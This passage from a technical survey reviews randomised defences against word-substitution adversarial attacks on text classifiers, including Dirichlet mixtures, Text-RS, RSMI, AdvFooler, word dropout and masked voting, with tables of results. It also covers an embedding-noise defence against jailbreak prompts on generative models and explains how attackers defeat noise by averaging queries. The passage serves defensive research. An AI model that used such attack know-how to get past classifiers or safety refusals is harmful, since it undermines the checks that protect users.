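As with plain averages, a problem arises when a word and its replacement have different synonym sets. Suppose "comical" again has the extra synonym "laughable" at (−5, 2), and the attacker replaces "funny" with "comical". A random draw that gives weights of 0.2 to "funny" and "amusing" and 0.3 to "comical" and "laughable" produces the point (0.3, 1.9). This point lies outside the triangle that contains all mixtures for "funny", so a network trained only on those mixtures has never received it.

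Zhou and colleagues therefore train on a larger region that also includes the synonyms of a word's synonyms. They set $\alpha$ to 1.0 for direct synonyms and 0.5 for the more distant ones, which get half as much weight on average. At prediction time, they draw only from the word's direct synonyms.

Training also searches for the most harmful mixtures. The method starts from a random draw, adjusts the mixture weights three times in the direction that lowers the probability of the correct class, and trains the network on every mixture along the way. Each training step changes all the vectors in a mixture, so a word and its synonyms move together.

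To classify a new text, the method makes 16 copies, each with a fresh mixture for every word, and averages the resulting class probabilities, giving more weight to copies with more confident predictions. With two classes, a copy's weight is the cube of the difference between its two probabilities, so a copy with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 counts 64 times as much as one with 0.6 and 0.4.

Zhou and colleagues attacked 1,000 test texts per dataset. The table gives accuracy in per cent for an LSTM, a network that reads text word by word. "Random synonyms" is a comparison method that replaces each word with one whole synonym, both during training and in each of 16 copies of the text at prediction time.

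| Defence | IMDB, clean | IMDB, PWWS | IMDB, genetic attack | AG News, clean | AG News, genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.6 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 92.2 | 11.9 |
| Adversarial training | 85.6 | 35.4 | 32.0 | 92.4 | 78.8 |
| Random synonyms | 88.5 | 71.5 | 35.5 | 92.1 | 51.9 |
| Dirichlet mixtures | 87.5 | 84.0 | 82.8 | 92.0 | 89.4 |

These results depend on more than random mixing. Zhou and colleagues removed parts of the method from a convolutional network that scored 75.4% on IMDB under the genetic attack. Accuracy fell by 45.0 points without the synonyms of synonyms and by 34.6 points without the search for harmful mixtures. Removing both reduced accuracy to 17.0%. Using a single copy at prediction time instead of 16 lowered accuracy by 9.4 points.

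Mixtures did help when combined with the search. When Zhou and colleagues kept the search but drew a single word from the larger region, the network scored 54.6% under the genetic attack. With mixtures in which all the words had $\alpha = 1$, it scored 78.2%, but its clean accuracy was 82.4% rather than 85%.

The attackers in these tests took their substitutes from the synonym sets that the defender had trained on. Zhou and colleagues also ran TextFooler with its own synonyms, which the defender did not know. The method still beat adversarial training, by 30.6 points on AG News and 13.4 on IMDB, but they report only these differences, not the accuracies. They tested BERT only on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its accuracy under the genetic attack was 62.7% with the defence and 19.9% without it.

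### Sampling whole synonyms

*Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (Wang and Wang, 2020) introduced a simpler method that samples real words and leaves the embedding space unchanged. On each pass through the training data, the algorithm creates a new version of every text. It draws a substitution rate between a minimum and a maximum, picks that share of the words at random and replaces each with a random synonym. It does the same once to each new text before classification, without taking a vote across several variants. The training set stays the same size, but over many passes the network learns from a wide range of variants.

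On IMDB, the method raised a Bi-LSTM's accuracy under PWWS from 27.3% to 79.3% and lowered its clean accuracy from 89.5% to 86.5%. Wang and Wang also report better results than the Synonym Encoding Method, but they copied that method's figures from its original paper. The attacks in the two papers were probably not equally strong, because the undefended Bi-LSTM's accuracy under attack was only 1.8% in the original paper, compared with 27.3% in Wang and Wang's.

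The strongest attack that Wang and Wang tried was PWWS, which never revises a swap. The "random synonyms" row in the table above suggests that PWWS is too easy a test, because that closely related method kept 71.5% accuracy on IMDB under PWWS but only 35.5% under the genetic attack. The genetic attack keeps a population of altered texts, so it can probably recover more easily when the classifier's output is misleading.

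### Treating a swap as a small shift

The random noise in Text-RS is not confined to the region among a word's synonyms. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Random Smooth-based Certified Defense against Text Adversarial Attack*, measured how far words in IMDB reviews lie from their four nearest synonyms in GloVe space. For each of the four, most distances were close to the mean, and the four means were similar. They concluded that a synonym swap can be treated as a small continuous shift, which random noise can imitate without searching through lists of words.

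For the $i$-th word of a text, the noise is

$$\xi_i \sim N(0,\ \alpha_i \sigma_i^2 I)$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the largest distance among the word's five nearest synonyms. The factor $\alpha_i$ (unrelated to the Dirichlet parameter) starts at 1, and training can lower it as far as 0 if the noise proves too strong. The network minimises the sum of three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{cls}} + \lambda_1 \lVert f(x) - f(x+\xi) \rVert_2 + \lambda_2 L_{\text{tr}}$$

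The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second penalises any difference between the outputs for the clean and the noisy text. The third, a synonym term, is similar to the one in Fast Triplet Metric Learning. Text-RS therefore needs a synonym list for training, both to set the noise and to compute the third term.

At prediction time, the classifier labels 20 noisy copies of the text. A statistical test then compares how often the two most common labels occur. If the difference could easily be due to chance, the system returns no label. Zhang and colleagues do not explain how their accuracy figures count these cases.

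On IMDB, Text-RS kept 81.8% accuracy under PWWS with a convolutional network and 81.3% with a Bi-LSTM, compared with 5.3% and 3.6% for the undefended networks. Clean accuracy fell by 2.1 and 1.3 points. The results were much weaker for BERT, which kept 38.3% accuracy under BERT-Attack, compared with 10.5% undefended, although its clean accuracy hardly changed (91.2% compared with 91.4%). Many of BERT-Attack's substitutes probably lie outside the region the noise covers. Each figure comes from only 500 attacked texts.

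Zhang and colleagues also added the parts of the method one by one to the convolutional network:

| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no noise | 88.8 | 5.3 | 7.3 |
| Ordinary training, noise at prediction time only | 78.4 | 66.8 | 65.3 |
| Noise of fixed size in training too | 85.1 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| Learned noise size | 85.6 | 76.9 | 78.1 |
| Learned noise size and synonym term | 86.7 | 81.8 | 82.3 |

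Adding noise at prediction time accounts for most of the gain in accuracy under attack, even in a network trained without noise. Training with noise of the same size mainly recovered clean accuracy lost to the noise. Letting the network learn how much noise to add to each word then improved accuracy under the PWWS attack by almost 10 points.

### Why equal noise in every direction fits words poorly

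The geometry of word vectors helps explain the benefit of a learned noise size. The GloVe vectors in these experiments have 300 numbers. Noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every number has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{300}$, or about $17\sigma$, but it typically moves the vector by only about $\sigma$ in any one direction, such as from "funny" to "comical".

The noise therefore needs a $\sigma$ close to $D$ to reach a synonym at distance $D$, and it then moves the word about 17 times as far as the synonym. Five synonyms span at most 5 of the 300 dimensions, so on average at least 98% of the noise (measured by squared length) moves the word in directions that lead to none of them. Taken literally, the formula for Text-RS starts training at exactly this noise level, which may be why the version with fixed noise did much worse than the one that could reduce it.

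The distance to the nearest synonyms also varies from word to word. A single $\sigma$ that covers one word's synonyms may be too small for another word and may move a third word's vector close to those of unrelated words. Text-RS sets the noise separately for each word, and after training, words with more distant synonyms tended to have more noise. Several swaps in one text make the problem worse, because ten swaps of equal size move the whole input about 3.2 times as far as one. The theory behind Text-RS requires the noise on each word to grow by the same factor.

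Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, make the same objection to regions of a fixed shape. A ball around a word either misses some of its synonyms or includes much empty space. They recommend using all mixtures of the synonyms' vectors, which form the smallest convex region that contains every synonym. Zhou and colleagues sample from the same kind of region, but Dong and colleagues use it for adversarial training. They search it for the point that most harms the classifier, with a term that favours points close to real words.

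On IMDB, an LSTM trained on worst-case points from a ball around each word vector had 20.1% accuracy under the genetic attack, compared with 79.0% for one trained on mixtures of synonym vectors. The shape of the region may not explain the whole gap, because training on mixtures, unlike training with the ball, also adjusts the vectors of all the synonyms together.

Replacing whole words at random, without regard to meaning, also greatly reduces accuracy. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (2026) reports a test on a classifier that takes text and an image together. Replacing a tenth of the text's tokens (words or pieces of words) with random ones cut accuracy from 100% to 75.71%, and replacing a quarter cut it to 32.38%. The strongest image noise tested lowered accuracy only to 88.57%, but in that case the system removed noise from the image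 before classifying it.

*Text-CRS* (2023) avoids such damage by ranking a word's synonyms by similarity and sampling close ones more often than distant ones, with probabilities that fall in steps. Each sampled replacement is a real word, but the method again needs a synonym list.

### Noise inside the network and masks on influential words

RSMI, short for randomised smoothing with masked inference, needs no synonym list. Moon, Joty and colleagues (2023), in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications*, add the noise further inside the network, to the output of three or four of its layers:

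$$h_l \leftarrow h_l + \delta, \qquad \delta \sim N(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

They also hide the words that influence the answer most, since an attacker is likely to have changed those. To find them, the method calculates how strongly the loss $L$ of the noisy classifier $G$ reacts to a small change in each word's vector $x_t$:

$$s_t = \lVert \nabla_{x_t} L(G(x), y) \rVert_2$$

In training, $y$ is the correct label. The method masks the two to four words with the highest scores and adds the gradients to the word vectors to disturb them further, so the network has to rely on the rest of the text. At prediction time, the correct label is unknown, so the method uses the model's first prediction as $y$. In the bowling-club review, "swell" would probably get a high score, and the network would have to classify the sentence without it.

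Moon and colleagues point out that masking resembles a defence based on synonyms. BERT can predict hidden words, so its answer for a text $m$ with one masked word is roughly an average over the words $s$ that could fill the gap:

$$p(y \mid m) \approx \sum_{s} p(y \mid m, s)\, p(s \mid m)$$

Here the weights come from the context rather than from a thesaurus or a random draw. But the words that fit the context can include antonyms, as they do in BERT-Attack.

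Prediction takes up to two rounds. The classifier first labels the masked text five times, adding new noise each time, and a statistical test checks whether the majority is clear. If it is not, the method makes 50 more copies of the text, each with a different random choice of influential words masked, and combines the labels the classifier gives them.

Under attack by TextFooler on IMDB, BERT was 56.4% accurate with this defence and 5.9% accurate after ordinary training. RoBERTa was 73.4% accurate with the defence and 0.5% without it. Clean accuracy rose from 90.6% to 92.2% for BERT and hardly changed for RoBERTa. When Moon and colleagues kept the noise but masked no words at prediction time, accuracy under TextFooler was 34.9% for BERT and 47.0% for RoBERTa. Training took 1.9 times as long as usual, and prediction took 3.5 times as long.

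RSMI comes with a proof that the classifier's answer stays the same within a certain distance of the input. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker's substitutes may fall outside that distance, so the evidence that RSMI defends against synonym attacks is experimental.

### A steadier model or a misled attacker

Noise at prediction time can raise accuracy under attack in two ways. It can make the classifier's decision more stable around each word, so fewer harmful swaps exist. It can also distort the scores an attacker uses to rank words and choose substitutes, which makes harmful swaps harder to find but doesn't remove them.

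AdvFooler relies on misleading the attacker. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) take a trained model and add a little noise to every layer each time it classifies a text. The method needs no extra training, synonym list or voting. They choose the largest amount of noise that lowers clean accuracy by at most one point.

In symbols, with $x_{/w}$ for the text without the word $w$, the importance that TextFooler assigns to the word is

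$$I_w = f_y(x) - f_y(x_{/w})$$

Noise in the layers makes the importance score $I_w$ vary randomly around its true value. In one news item, it changed the word ranked as most important from "Airlines" to "Yesterday". An attacker misled by such a ranking uses queries on words that hardly matter.

On IMDB, the noise raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler from 11.9% to 49.1%, and the average number of queries rose from 439 to 2,759. On AG News, accuracy rose from 36.8% to 50.1%. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.24 points on IMDB and 0.53 on AG News. The noise also helped models that already had another defence. On IMDB, for example, a BERT model with a form of adversarial training improved from 28.9% to 50.3% accuracy under attack.

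But Hoang and colleagues state that texts which fool the original model also fool the noisy one, because weak noise rarely changes the predicted label. The defence would therefore do little to stop an attacker who can prepare texts on an undefended copy or already has a dictionary of substitutions like that of Enhos and colleagues. Hoang and colleagues report that the defence also helped against label-only and white-box attacks, though they regard these attacks as outside its main purpose.

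An attacker can also reduce the effect of the noise by repeating queries and averaging the results. Suppose that "well" has a true importance of 0.30 and "parking" 0.05, and that noise adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each measurement. If the attacker measures each word once, they rank the two in the wrong order about 19% of the time. If they average 16 measurements of each word, the error rate falls to about 1 in 5,000. The noise then only increases the number of queries needed for the ranking step, by a factor of 16.

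Moon and colleagues measured how much of RSMI's apparent strength comes from limiting what the attacker can observe about the model. In their main tests, they averaged the scores of the noisy copies instead of taking a vote, because a vote hides small changes in confidence from TextFooler and PWWS. When they switched to a vote, BERT's accuracy on IMDB under TextFooler rose from 56.4% to 77.2%. The training and the noise were the same, so most of the 20.8-point gain probably came from hindering the attack's search.

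Moon and colleagues found a similar effect in a simpler defence that masks words at random. With two masked words per copy, TextFooler-style attacks had a success rate of 76.57% when the model used one copy, 90.84% with five and 96.27% with 50. More copies should help a stable model, since they give a better estimate of its majority answer, but here they helped the attacker by making the feedback less noisy. The researchers conclude that random masking protected the model largely by making that feedback harder to use.

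Randomness also makes a successful attack less likely to work again. Moon and colleagues took texts that had fooled RSMI and classified them again 1,000 times with fresh noise and masks, and the model got most of them right in each run. But an attacker who needs only one success can resubmit the text, so randomness helps more where repeated attempts are expensive or conspicuous.

There is better evidence that Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble makes the model itself steadier. The convolutional network still had about 66% accuracy under the genetic attack when it used a single noisy copy instead of 16. Leaving out the larger training region or the search for harmful mixtures reduced accuracy far more, so most of the protection seems to come from training. The source of Text-RS's protection is less clear, because noise at prediction time both smooths the decision and disturbs the attacker, and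 the published tests do not separate these effects.

### Embedding noise in generative models

Researchers have since tried adding noise to embeddings in language models that write text. Attacks on these models are prompts that get them to write what they would normally refuse to, and they usually involve much more than synonym swaps. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (Hase, Rashid and colleagues, 2025) describes a defence called RESTA, which makes ten copies of the prompt and adds random noise to the vectors of the user's part, but not to those of the operator's fixed instructions. The model predicts the next token from each copy, and RESTA adds the most common prediction to the answer. After 20 tokens, the model continues without noise, because an answer that begins as a refusal usually remains one.

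Hase and colleagues compared noise of equal size in every direction with directional noise, which only lengthens or shortens a word's vector. They reasoned that a vector's direction may carry most of its meaning. Against one type of attack, equal noise took effect at a $\sigma$ of 0.01 to 0.04, while directional noise needed 0.2 to 1.2. Much of this difference arises because equal noise is added to each of the several thousand numbers in a vector, while directional noise has only one dimension. No type of noise was best throughout. Directional noise gave the best balance against prompts that another language model had rewritten in fluent prose, but a looser variant did better against prompts found by random search.

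The table shows attack success and two measures of usefulness, all in per cent. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a model's answers to a reference model's, and IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that a program can check. Vicuna and Llama 2 are open models from 2023.

| Model and type of attack | Attack success | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, machine-optimised ending, strong noise | 94 → 2 | 61.5 → 50.3 | 47 → 27.5 |
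| Vicuna, fluent rewriting, weak noise | 84.1 → 50 | 61.5 → 60.5 | 47 → 44.4 |
| Vicuna, fluent rewriting, strong noise | 84.1 → 30.4 | 61.5 → 50.3 | 47 → 27.5 |
| Vicuna, random search | 96 → 44 | 61.5 → 59.2 | 47 → 34.8 |
| Llama 2, random search | 69 → 0 | 51 → 48.9 | 38.3 → 36.8 |

With strong noise, Vicuna followed checkable instructions little more than half as often as before. Attacks that fluently rewrote the text still succeeded in almost a third of cases at that noise level. This agrees with a wider assessment in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) that random noise is easy to apply to characters and words but hard to apply to whole sentences. *CluCERT* (2025), another smoothing method for large language models, works with words instead of vectors, masking some at random and replacing them with similar ones.

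The attack prompts in the RESTA tests came from a public collection, and nobody had adapted them to the defence. The attack success rates measured with the defence are therefore probably too low, just as testing on old attack texts makes a defended classifier look more robust than it is. Hase and colleagues also chose the type and strength of the noise separately for each attack, whereas an operator would have to choose one setting before knowing which attack was coming.

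## Dropping words during training

Word dropout removes each word of a training text with some probability and leaves the label unchanged, so the network has to learn to classify the text without the missing words. Unlike most noise methods, it does not depend on a good synonym list or a carefully chosen noise level. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (2024) finds that a significant portion of successful attack texts differ from the original in only one word, which is a reason to reduce a model's dependence on single words.

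Later work traces the method to Iyyer, Manjunatha and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Unordered Composition Rivals Syntactic Methods for Text Classification*. There are several ways to remove a word. The version in *Rethinking Perturbations in Encoder-Decoders for Fast Training* (2021) replaces its vector with zeros. If $p$ is the probability of dropping a word, the network receives

$$\tilde{v}_i = b_i v_i, \qquad b_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{with probability } p \\ 1 & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases}$$

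Other versions replace the word with a marker or delete it. Deletion also puts words next to each other that were apart in the original. Each pass through the training data drops a new random selection of words, so the network trains on the same text with different words missing.

An example with invented numbers shows how the gaps change what the network learns. Networks usually minimise a loss of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability they give to the correct class. Suppose one model rates the bowling-club review positive with a probability of 0.98, but only 0.30 if "well" is missing. A second model gives 0.95 with the word and 0.85 without it. On the full text the first model has the lower loss, 0.02 compared with 0.05, so ordinary training prefers it. If "well" is missing in a tenth of the passes, the average losses are

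$$0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 1.20 \approx 0.14 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.16 \approx 0.06$$

and training now prefers the second model, which draws on the rest of the review as well.

### Missing words and switched-off units

Ordinary dropout, a standard technique for training neural networks, sets randomly chosen units inside the network (the numbers that one layer passes to the next) to zero at each training step. This keeps units from depending too much on one another, but every word of the text still enters the network. If many units respond to "well", the classifier can still base its decision on that word when half of them are switched off.

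Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2016), in *Learning Robust Representations of Text*, ran a test that shows the difference. They trained convolutional networks with and without ordinary dropout on four collections of short texts, and then replaced up to 30% of the words in the test texts with a marker. On MR, the film review sentences, accuracy fell from 80.5% to 76.5% without dropout and from 80.3% to 76.5% with half the units switched off in training. Across all four collections and three dropout rates, ordinary dropout changed accuracy at the highest noise level by between −0.3 and +1.4 points. (The paper's discussion calls this method "word dropout", although the networks dropped hidden units in training and lost words only in the test.)

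*To Transfer or Not to Transfer* (2020) suggests that a higher rate of ordinary dropout may keep a model from basing its predictions on individual words, though with lower test accuracy.

The figures from Li, Cohn and Baldwin also point to a weakness of random word dropout. Removing 30% of the words lowered the accuracy of their undefended networks by only 3.3 to 6.3 points. Synonym attacks do far more damage with far fewer changes because they target the words that matter. Random dropout mostly removes words that the network hardly uses, so the network learns little from those gaps.

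The problem grows with the number of words the attacker changes. Suppose that ten words show whether a review is positive or negative, and training drops each word with a probability of 0.1. On average, one of the ten is missing in each pass. Five or more are missing only about once in 600 passes, so the network is rarely trained to classify the review without them. A much higher drop rate would make such passes more common but would also remove much of the remaining text.

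### Dropping the words that matter most

In the narrow sense, adversarial word dropout means that, during training, the words that most affect the model's output are dropped more often than the rest. In a looser sense, the term also covers dropping words at random.

Sachan, Zaheer and Salakhutdinov (2018), in *Investigating the Working of Text Classifiers*, give a simple rule for this. After each training step, their method computes the gradient of the loss for each word's vector, the same measure of influence that RSMI uses. $A(w)$ is the average length of that gradient over the $T$ steps so far, and it sets the probability of dropping the word:

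$$A(w) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{s=1}^{T} \lVert \nabla_{v_w} L_s \rVert_2, \qquad P_{\text{drop}}(w) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{t}{A(w)}}$$

The constant $t$ is typically 0.001 or 0.0001. Take $t = 0.0001$ and two words with invented averages, "great" with $A = 0.0016$ and "scripted" with $A = 0.00016$. Then

$$P_{\text{drop}}(\text{great}) = 1 - \sqrt{0.0625} = 0.75, \qquad P_{\text{drop}}(\text{scripted}) = 1 - \sqrt{0.625} \approx 0.21$$

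so training hides "great" three times out of four and "scripted" about once in five. If $A(w)$ is below $t$, the formula gives a negative number, which in practice has to mean that the word always stays.

The average runs over all training steps, including those in which the word does not occur and its gradient is zero. "Great" and "scripted" could therefore have the same influence where they appear, with a gradient of length 0.016, yet have averages that differ tenfold because "great" appears in one step out of ten and "scripted" in one out of a hundred. The rule favours dropping words that are both influential and common. A rare word that determines how a few reviews are classified will seldom be dropped, even though an attacker who ranks the words of those reviews would find it immediately.

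Sachan and colleagues wanted to know whether classifiers understand sentences or merely spot keywords, and whether they can handle keywords absent from the training data. Their aim was not to stop attacks. They identified the phrases that best indicated each class and split the texts so that none of these phrases appeared in both the training and test sets. For example, enthusiastic reviews might contain "fantastic movie" or "absolutely amazing" in the training set and "outstanding performance" or "very impressive" in the test set. The table gives a Bi-LSTM's percentage accuracy before and after they added adaptive word dropout.

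| Texts | Random division | No shared keywords |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB, two classes | 91.4 → 91.2 | 83.1 → 86.0 |
| IMDB, five classes | 64.8 → 64.0 | 48.9 → 52.6 |
| Scientific abstracts, 127 classes | 67.8 → 67.2 | 46.5 → 49.1 |

The method recovered part of the accuracy lost to unseen keywords and lowered accuracy on the ordinary division by less than a point. Some of the gain may have come from a second form of dropout, which the adaptive version applied to the word vectors. These results are also limited evidence about synonym attacks. "Outstanding performance" is new to the network but is a genuine sign of a good review, whereas an attacker tries many substitutes and keeps the ones that mislead the model.

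The name itself appears in a paper on generating text, *Learning to Drop Out* (2022), by Miladinović, Shridhar and colleagues. They trained networks that compress a sentence into a short vector and then rebuild it word by word. Such networks tend to ignore the vector, because the preceding words are often enough to predict the next one. The researchers therefore added an adversary, a second network that scores the words and hides a fixed share of them, and trained it to make rebuilding as hard as possible. It learned to hide verbs and nouns more than punctuation, and in a collection of questions it picked words such as "what" and "how". The method reduces to uniform word dropout when a penalty keeps the adversary's scores almost purely random. The targeted version modelled text modestly better than uniform dropout, but the researchers did not test it against attacks.

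Two related methods target influential words for purposes other than defence. *MASKER* (2020) hides the keywords of a text and trains the classifier to reconstruct them from the context. It also discourages confident answers when the classifier sees the keywords without most of their context. *Adversarial Word Dilution as Text Data Augmentation in Low-Resource Regime* (2023) weakens influential words without removing them, by blending their vectors with the vector for "unknown word". It learns the blending proportions by making the text harder to classify, in order to make better use of small training sets.

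RSMI comes closest to a defence built on targeted word dropping, but it also adds noise and masks words at prediction time, which obscures the effect of targeted dropping in training alone.

### Adversarial dropout in recurrent networks

A similar name belongs to a method that drops no words at all. Park, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Dropout for Recurrent Neural Networks*, worked with recurrent networks, which carry a set of hidden units from each word to the next. Their method looks for the units whose removal would change the answer most. A mask $\epsilon$ holds a one for each unit that stays on and a zero for each that is off, and the same mask applies throughout the text. Starting from a base mask $\epsilon^0$, the method uses gradients to estimate each unit's influence and flips the most influential entries until it reaches a set limit. Training then adds a penalty for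 the difference $D$ between the two sets of predictions:

$$R = D\big[\,p(x, \epsilon^0)\ \|\ p(x, \epsilon^{\text{adv}})\,\big]$$

On IMDB, this reduced the share of misclassified reviews from 7.16% to 6.01%, while random dropout of the same units reduced it only to 7.04%. Training on the most harmful small shifts of the word vectors did slightly better, at 5.91%, and combining the two methods brought the error down to 5.69%. Lower error on ordinary reviews does not necessarily mean more robustness to synonym attacks, which Park and colleagues did not test. Dropping units this way makes the network less dependent on a few of them, but as with ordinary dropout, the remaining units can still depend on the same word.

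### The Word-Level Adversarial Defense Layer

Erkul and colleagues tested a method with word dropout against synonym attacks in an undated student report from ETH Zurich. During training, the method's layer deletes words at a rate of 0.1 and swaps words for synonyms at a rate of 0.25. On average, a 200-word review loses 20 words and has up to 45 swapped. Higher rates reduced clean accuracy.

They trained three kinds of network on IMDB, AG News and Yahoo! Answers, a set of questions and answers sorted by topic. They attacked the defended models directly with PWWS, the genetic attack and BAE, which takes its substitutes from BERT. They did not run the genetic attack on BERT. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent and the average change in accuracy under attack, in points.

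| Model | Texts | Clean accuracy | Change under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | IMDB | 91.7 → 88.2 | +33.8 |
| BERT | AG News | 91.7 → 91.5 | +6.3 |
| BERT | Yahoo! Answers | 74.7 → 74.3 | −0.6 |
| Convolutional network | IMDB | 80.0 → 78.9 | +11.9 |
| Convolutional network | AG News | 89.0 → 88.1 | +1.4 |
| Convolutional network | Yahoo! Answers | 63.1 → 62.4 | +3.0 |
| Bi-LSTM | IMDB | 80.3 → 76.9 | +2.7 |
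| Bi-LSTM | AG News | 90.2 → 90.2 | +3.2 |
| Bi-LSTM | Yahoo! Answers | 70.9 → 71.0 | +5.5 |

On IMDB, undefended BERT averaged 19.5% accuracy under the two attacks, so the defended model must have reached about 53%. Adversarial training raised BERT's average by only 4.7 points, although its attack texts came from a Bi-LSTM and may not have suited BERT well.

With only 200 texts per attack, chance could easily produce a difference of up to about 10 points between two accuracies near 50%. The 34-point gain is far too large to be due to chance, but chance may explain most of the other changes, including BERT's 6.3-point gain on AG News and its slight loss on Yahoo! Answers. Erkul and colleagues conclude that the attacks remain stronger than any of the defences they tried.

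The large gain is also hard to attribute, because the layer combines deletion with synonym swaps. The swaps and the substitutes in PWWS both come from WordNet, so BERT may have seen many of the attacker's words during training. Erkul and colleagues varied the swap rate from 0.2 to 0.8 for the convolutional network on AG News. Accuracy under PWWS stayed between 21.4% and 23.6%, slightly below the undefended network's 25.5%, so neither part of the layer seems to have helped in that setting. Erkul and colleagues did not vary the deletion rate or train BERT with deletion alone.

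### Looking for a test of word dropout alone

No study through 2026 seems to have tested word dropout during training on its own against synonym attacks. Researchers could do this simply by training the same classifier at several drop rates, without adding synonyms, noise or voting, and generating new attacks against each version.

The closest recent test is on detectors of machine-written text. In *Iron Sharpens Iron*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained such a detector with random masking and with the random deletion used in *CERT-ED*, among other defences. They measured how often attacks made it accept a machine-written text as human. The table gives the attack success rates in per cent.

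| Attack | No defence | Random masking | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWWS | 61.5 | 14.8 | 11.1 |
| TextFooler | 72.3 | 17.4 | 11.1 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.5 | 12.4 | 6.0 |
| GREATER-A | 96.6 | 63.6 | 62.2 |

The gains in the first three rows may not come from training alone, though they look like strong support for dropping words. Li, Zhang and colleagues class both defences as ways of enlarging the training data, but in their original form the two methods also alter the text many times at prediction time and take a vote. The paper does not state whether the detector kept that step.

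The researchers altered only machine-written training texts, so the detector may have learned to treat damaged text as a sign of machine writing. That would make attacks fail without making the detector any better at classifying texts with changed words. The protection also depends on the attack, as the last row shows. GREATER-A, which the same paper introduces, uses a second, openly available model to find the important words and choose replacements, and it still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

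Researchers have also continued to study masking for other purposes. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) masks or randomly replaces tokens to make better use of scarce training text, and evaluates the resulting language models on unaltered text.

### Why a gap does not teach the substitute

Even a perfect version of word dropout would leave part of the problem unsolved, because an attacker who replaces "well" also adds "swell". Suppose a simple classifier adds up a score for each word and rates a review positive if the total is above zero. "Well" contributes +2, the rest of the review +1.5, and "swell" −3, perhaps because the word happened to occur in a few negative reviews. A softmax over the two classes turns the totals into probabilities:

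| Version of the review | Total score | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| With "well" | 3.5 | 0.97 |
| With a gap | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| With "swell" | −1.5 | 0.18 |

The classifier gets the review right without "well", as word dropout trains it to do, but the attack still works. Training with "well" removed does not directly change the score of "swell", because that word was not in the text. Dropout can help indirectly by raising the contribution of the remaining words until they outweigh the −3. If the attack substitutes several words at once, the rest of the text would have to outweigh all the substitutes combined.

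In the 2026 pretraining study, the mask is a special token that never occurs in ordinary text, so the model can learn that it carries no information about the missing word. A random substitute does carry information, and nothing marks it as false, which is why the study describes random replacement as harder but more realistic noise.

Training the network on real substitutes addresses the problem more directly. Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, found that adding data similar to the attacks during training prevented many of them. Li, Cohn and Baldwin (2017), in *Robust Training under Linguistic Adversity*, trained a convolutional network on texts with plausible changes of wording and grammar. It did better overall than with ordinary dropout, though the tests used sentiment datasets and did not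 include a synonym attack. In both cases the network can learn how the new words relate to the label, which it cannot learn when words are simply dropped. However, the defender again has to guess which words an attacker will use.

Word dropout avoids that guess, but if words are dropped only during training, the classifier still receives all of the attacker's words at prediction time. In the example, the classifier would have answered correctly if "swell" had been missing from the attacked review, which is a reason to drop words at prediction time too.

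## Deleting words at prediction time and taking a vote

A defender rarely knows which words an attacker has substituted, but can delete random words from many copies of a text, classify each copy and return the most common label. This should work if an attack changes few words and depends on their combined effect. The texts an attack produces also tend to lie close to the boundary between two classes, so deleting one or two of the substitutes may restore the original label.

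*Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote* directly tests this idea. The researchers took 1,000 news items that a convolutional network classified correctly, attacked them with TextFooler and replaced random words with a marker for "unknown". With 40% of the words masked, half of the attacked texts returned to the correct label, and over 90% of the unattacked texts kept theirs.

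Newer models show a similar fragility. In *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, Tuck and Verma (2026) masked single words and measured how far the text's internal representation moved in RoBERTa and DeBERTa, across three datasets and three attacks. Masking a random word moved the representations of attacked texts about 1.9 times as far as those of unattacked ones. However, they included only attacked texts that had fooled an undefended model. An attacker who targets the vote itself may produce texts that are less sensitive to masking.

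### How often the attacker's words survive

If a defence deletes each word independently with probability $p$, all $d$ of the attacker's words survive in a share of the copies equal to

$$P(\text{all survive}) = (1-p)^d$$

The table gives this share in per cent.

| Changed words | 10% deleted | 30% deleted | 50% deleted | 70% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| 2 | 81 | 49 | 25 | 9 |
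| 5 | 59 | 17 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 35 | 3 | 0.1 | under 0.1 |

If an attack works only when all its words are present, and the classifier gets every other copy right, the vote recovers the correct label once the share in the table is below half. Deleting 7% of the text is enough against ten changed words, but five changed words require deleting 13%, and a single changed word requires deleting more than 50%. One-word attacks, which *Single Word Change is All You Need* found to be common, are therefore the hardest case for random deletion.

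Most attacks probably replace more words than they need to. If any three of five substitutes are enough to mislead the classifier, deleting half the words leaves at least three of them in exactly 50% of the copies, so the vote is equally likely to go either way. Deleting 70% of the words reduces that share to 16%.

Taking more copies makes the vote more reliable only if each copy is more likely than not to be classified correctly. If each copy has a 60% chance of getting the right label, a majority of 11 copies is right about 75% of the time and a majority of 101 copies about 98% of the time. If the chance is 40%, a majority of 101 copies is wrong about 98% of the time.

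*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies the same reasoning to search engines, where an attacker alters a document to raise its ranking. A vote over randomly masked copies cut the success rate of one word-substitution attack from 57.4% to 16.7%. The paper also derives a formal guarantee from the method.

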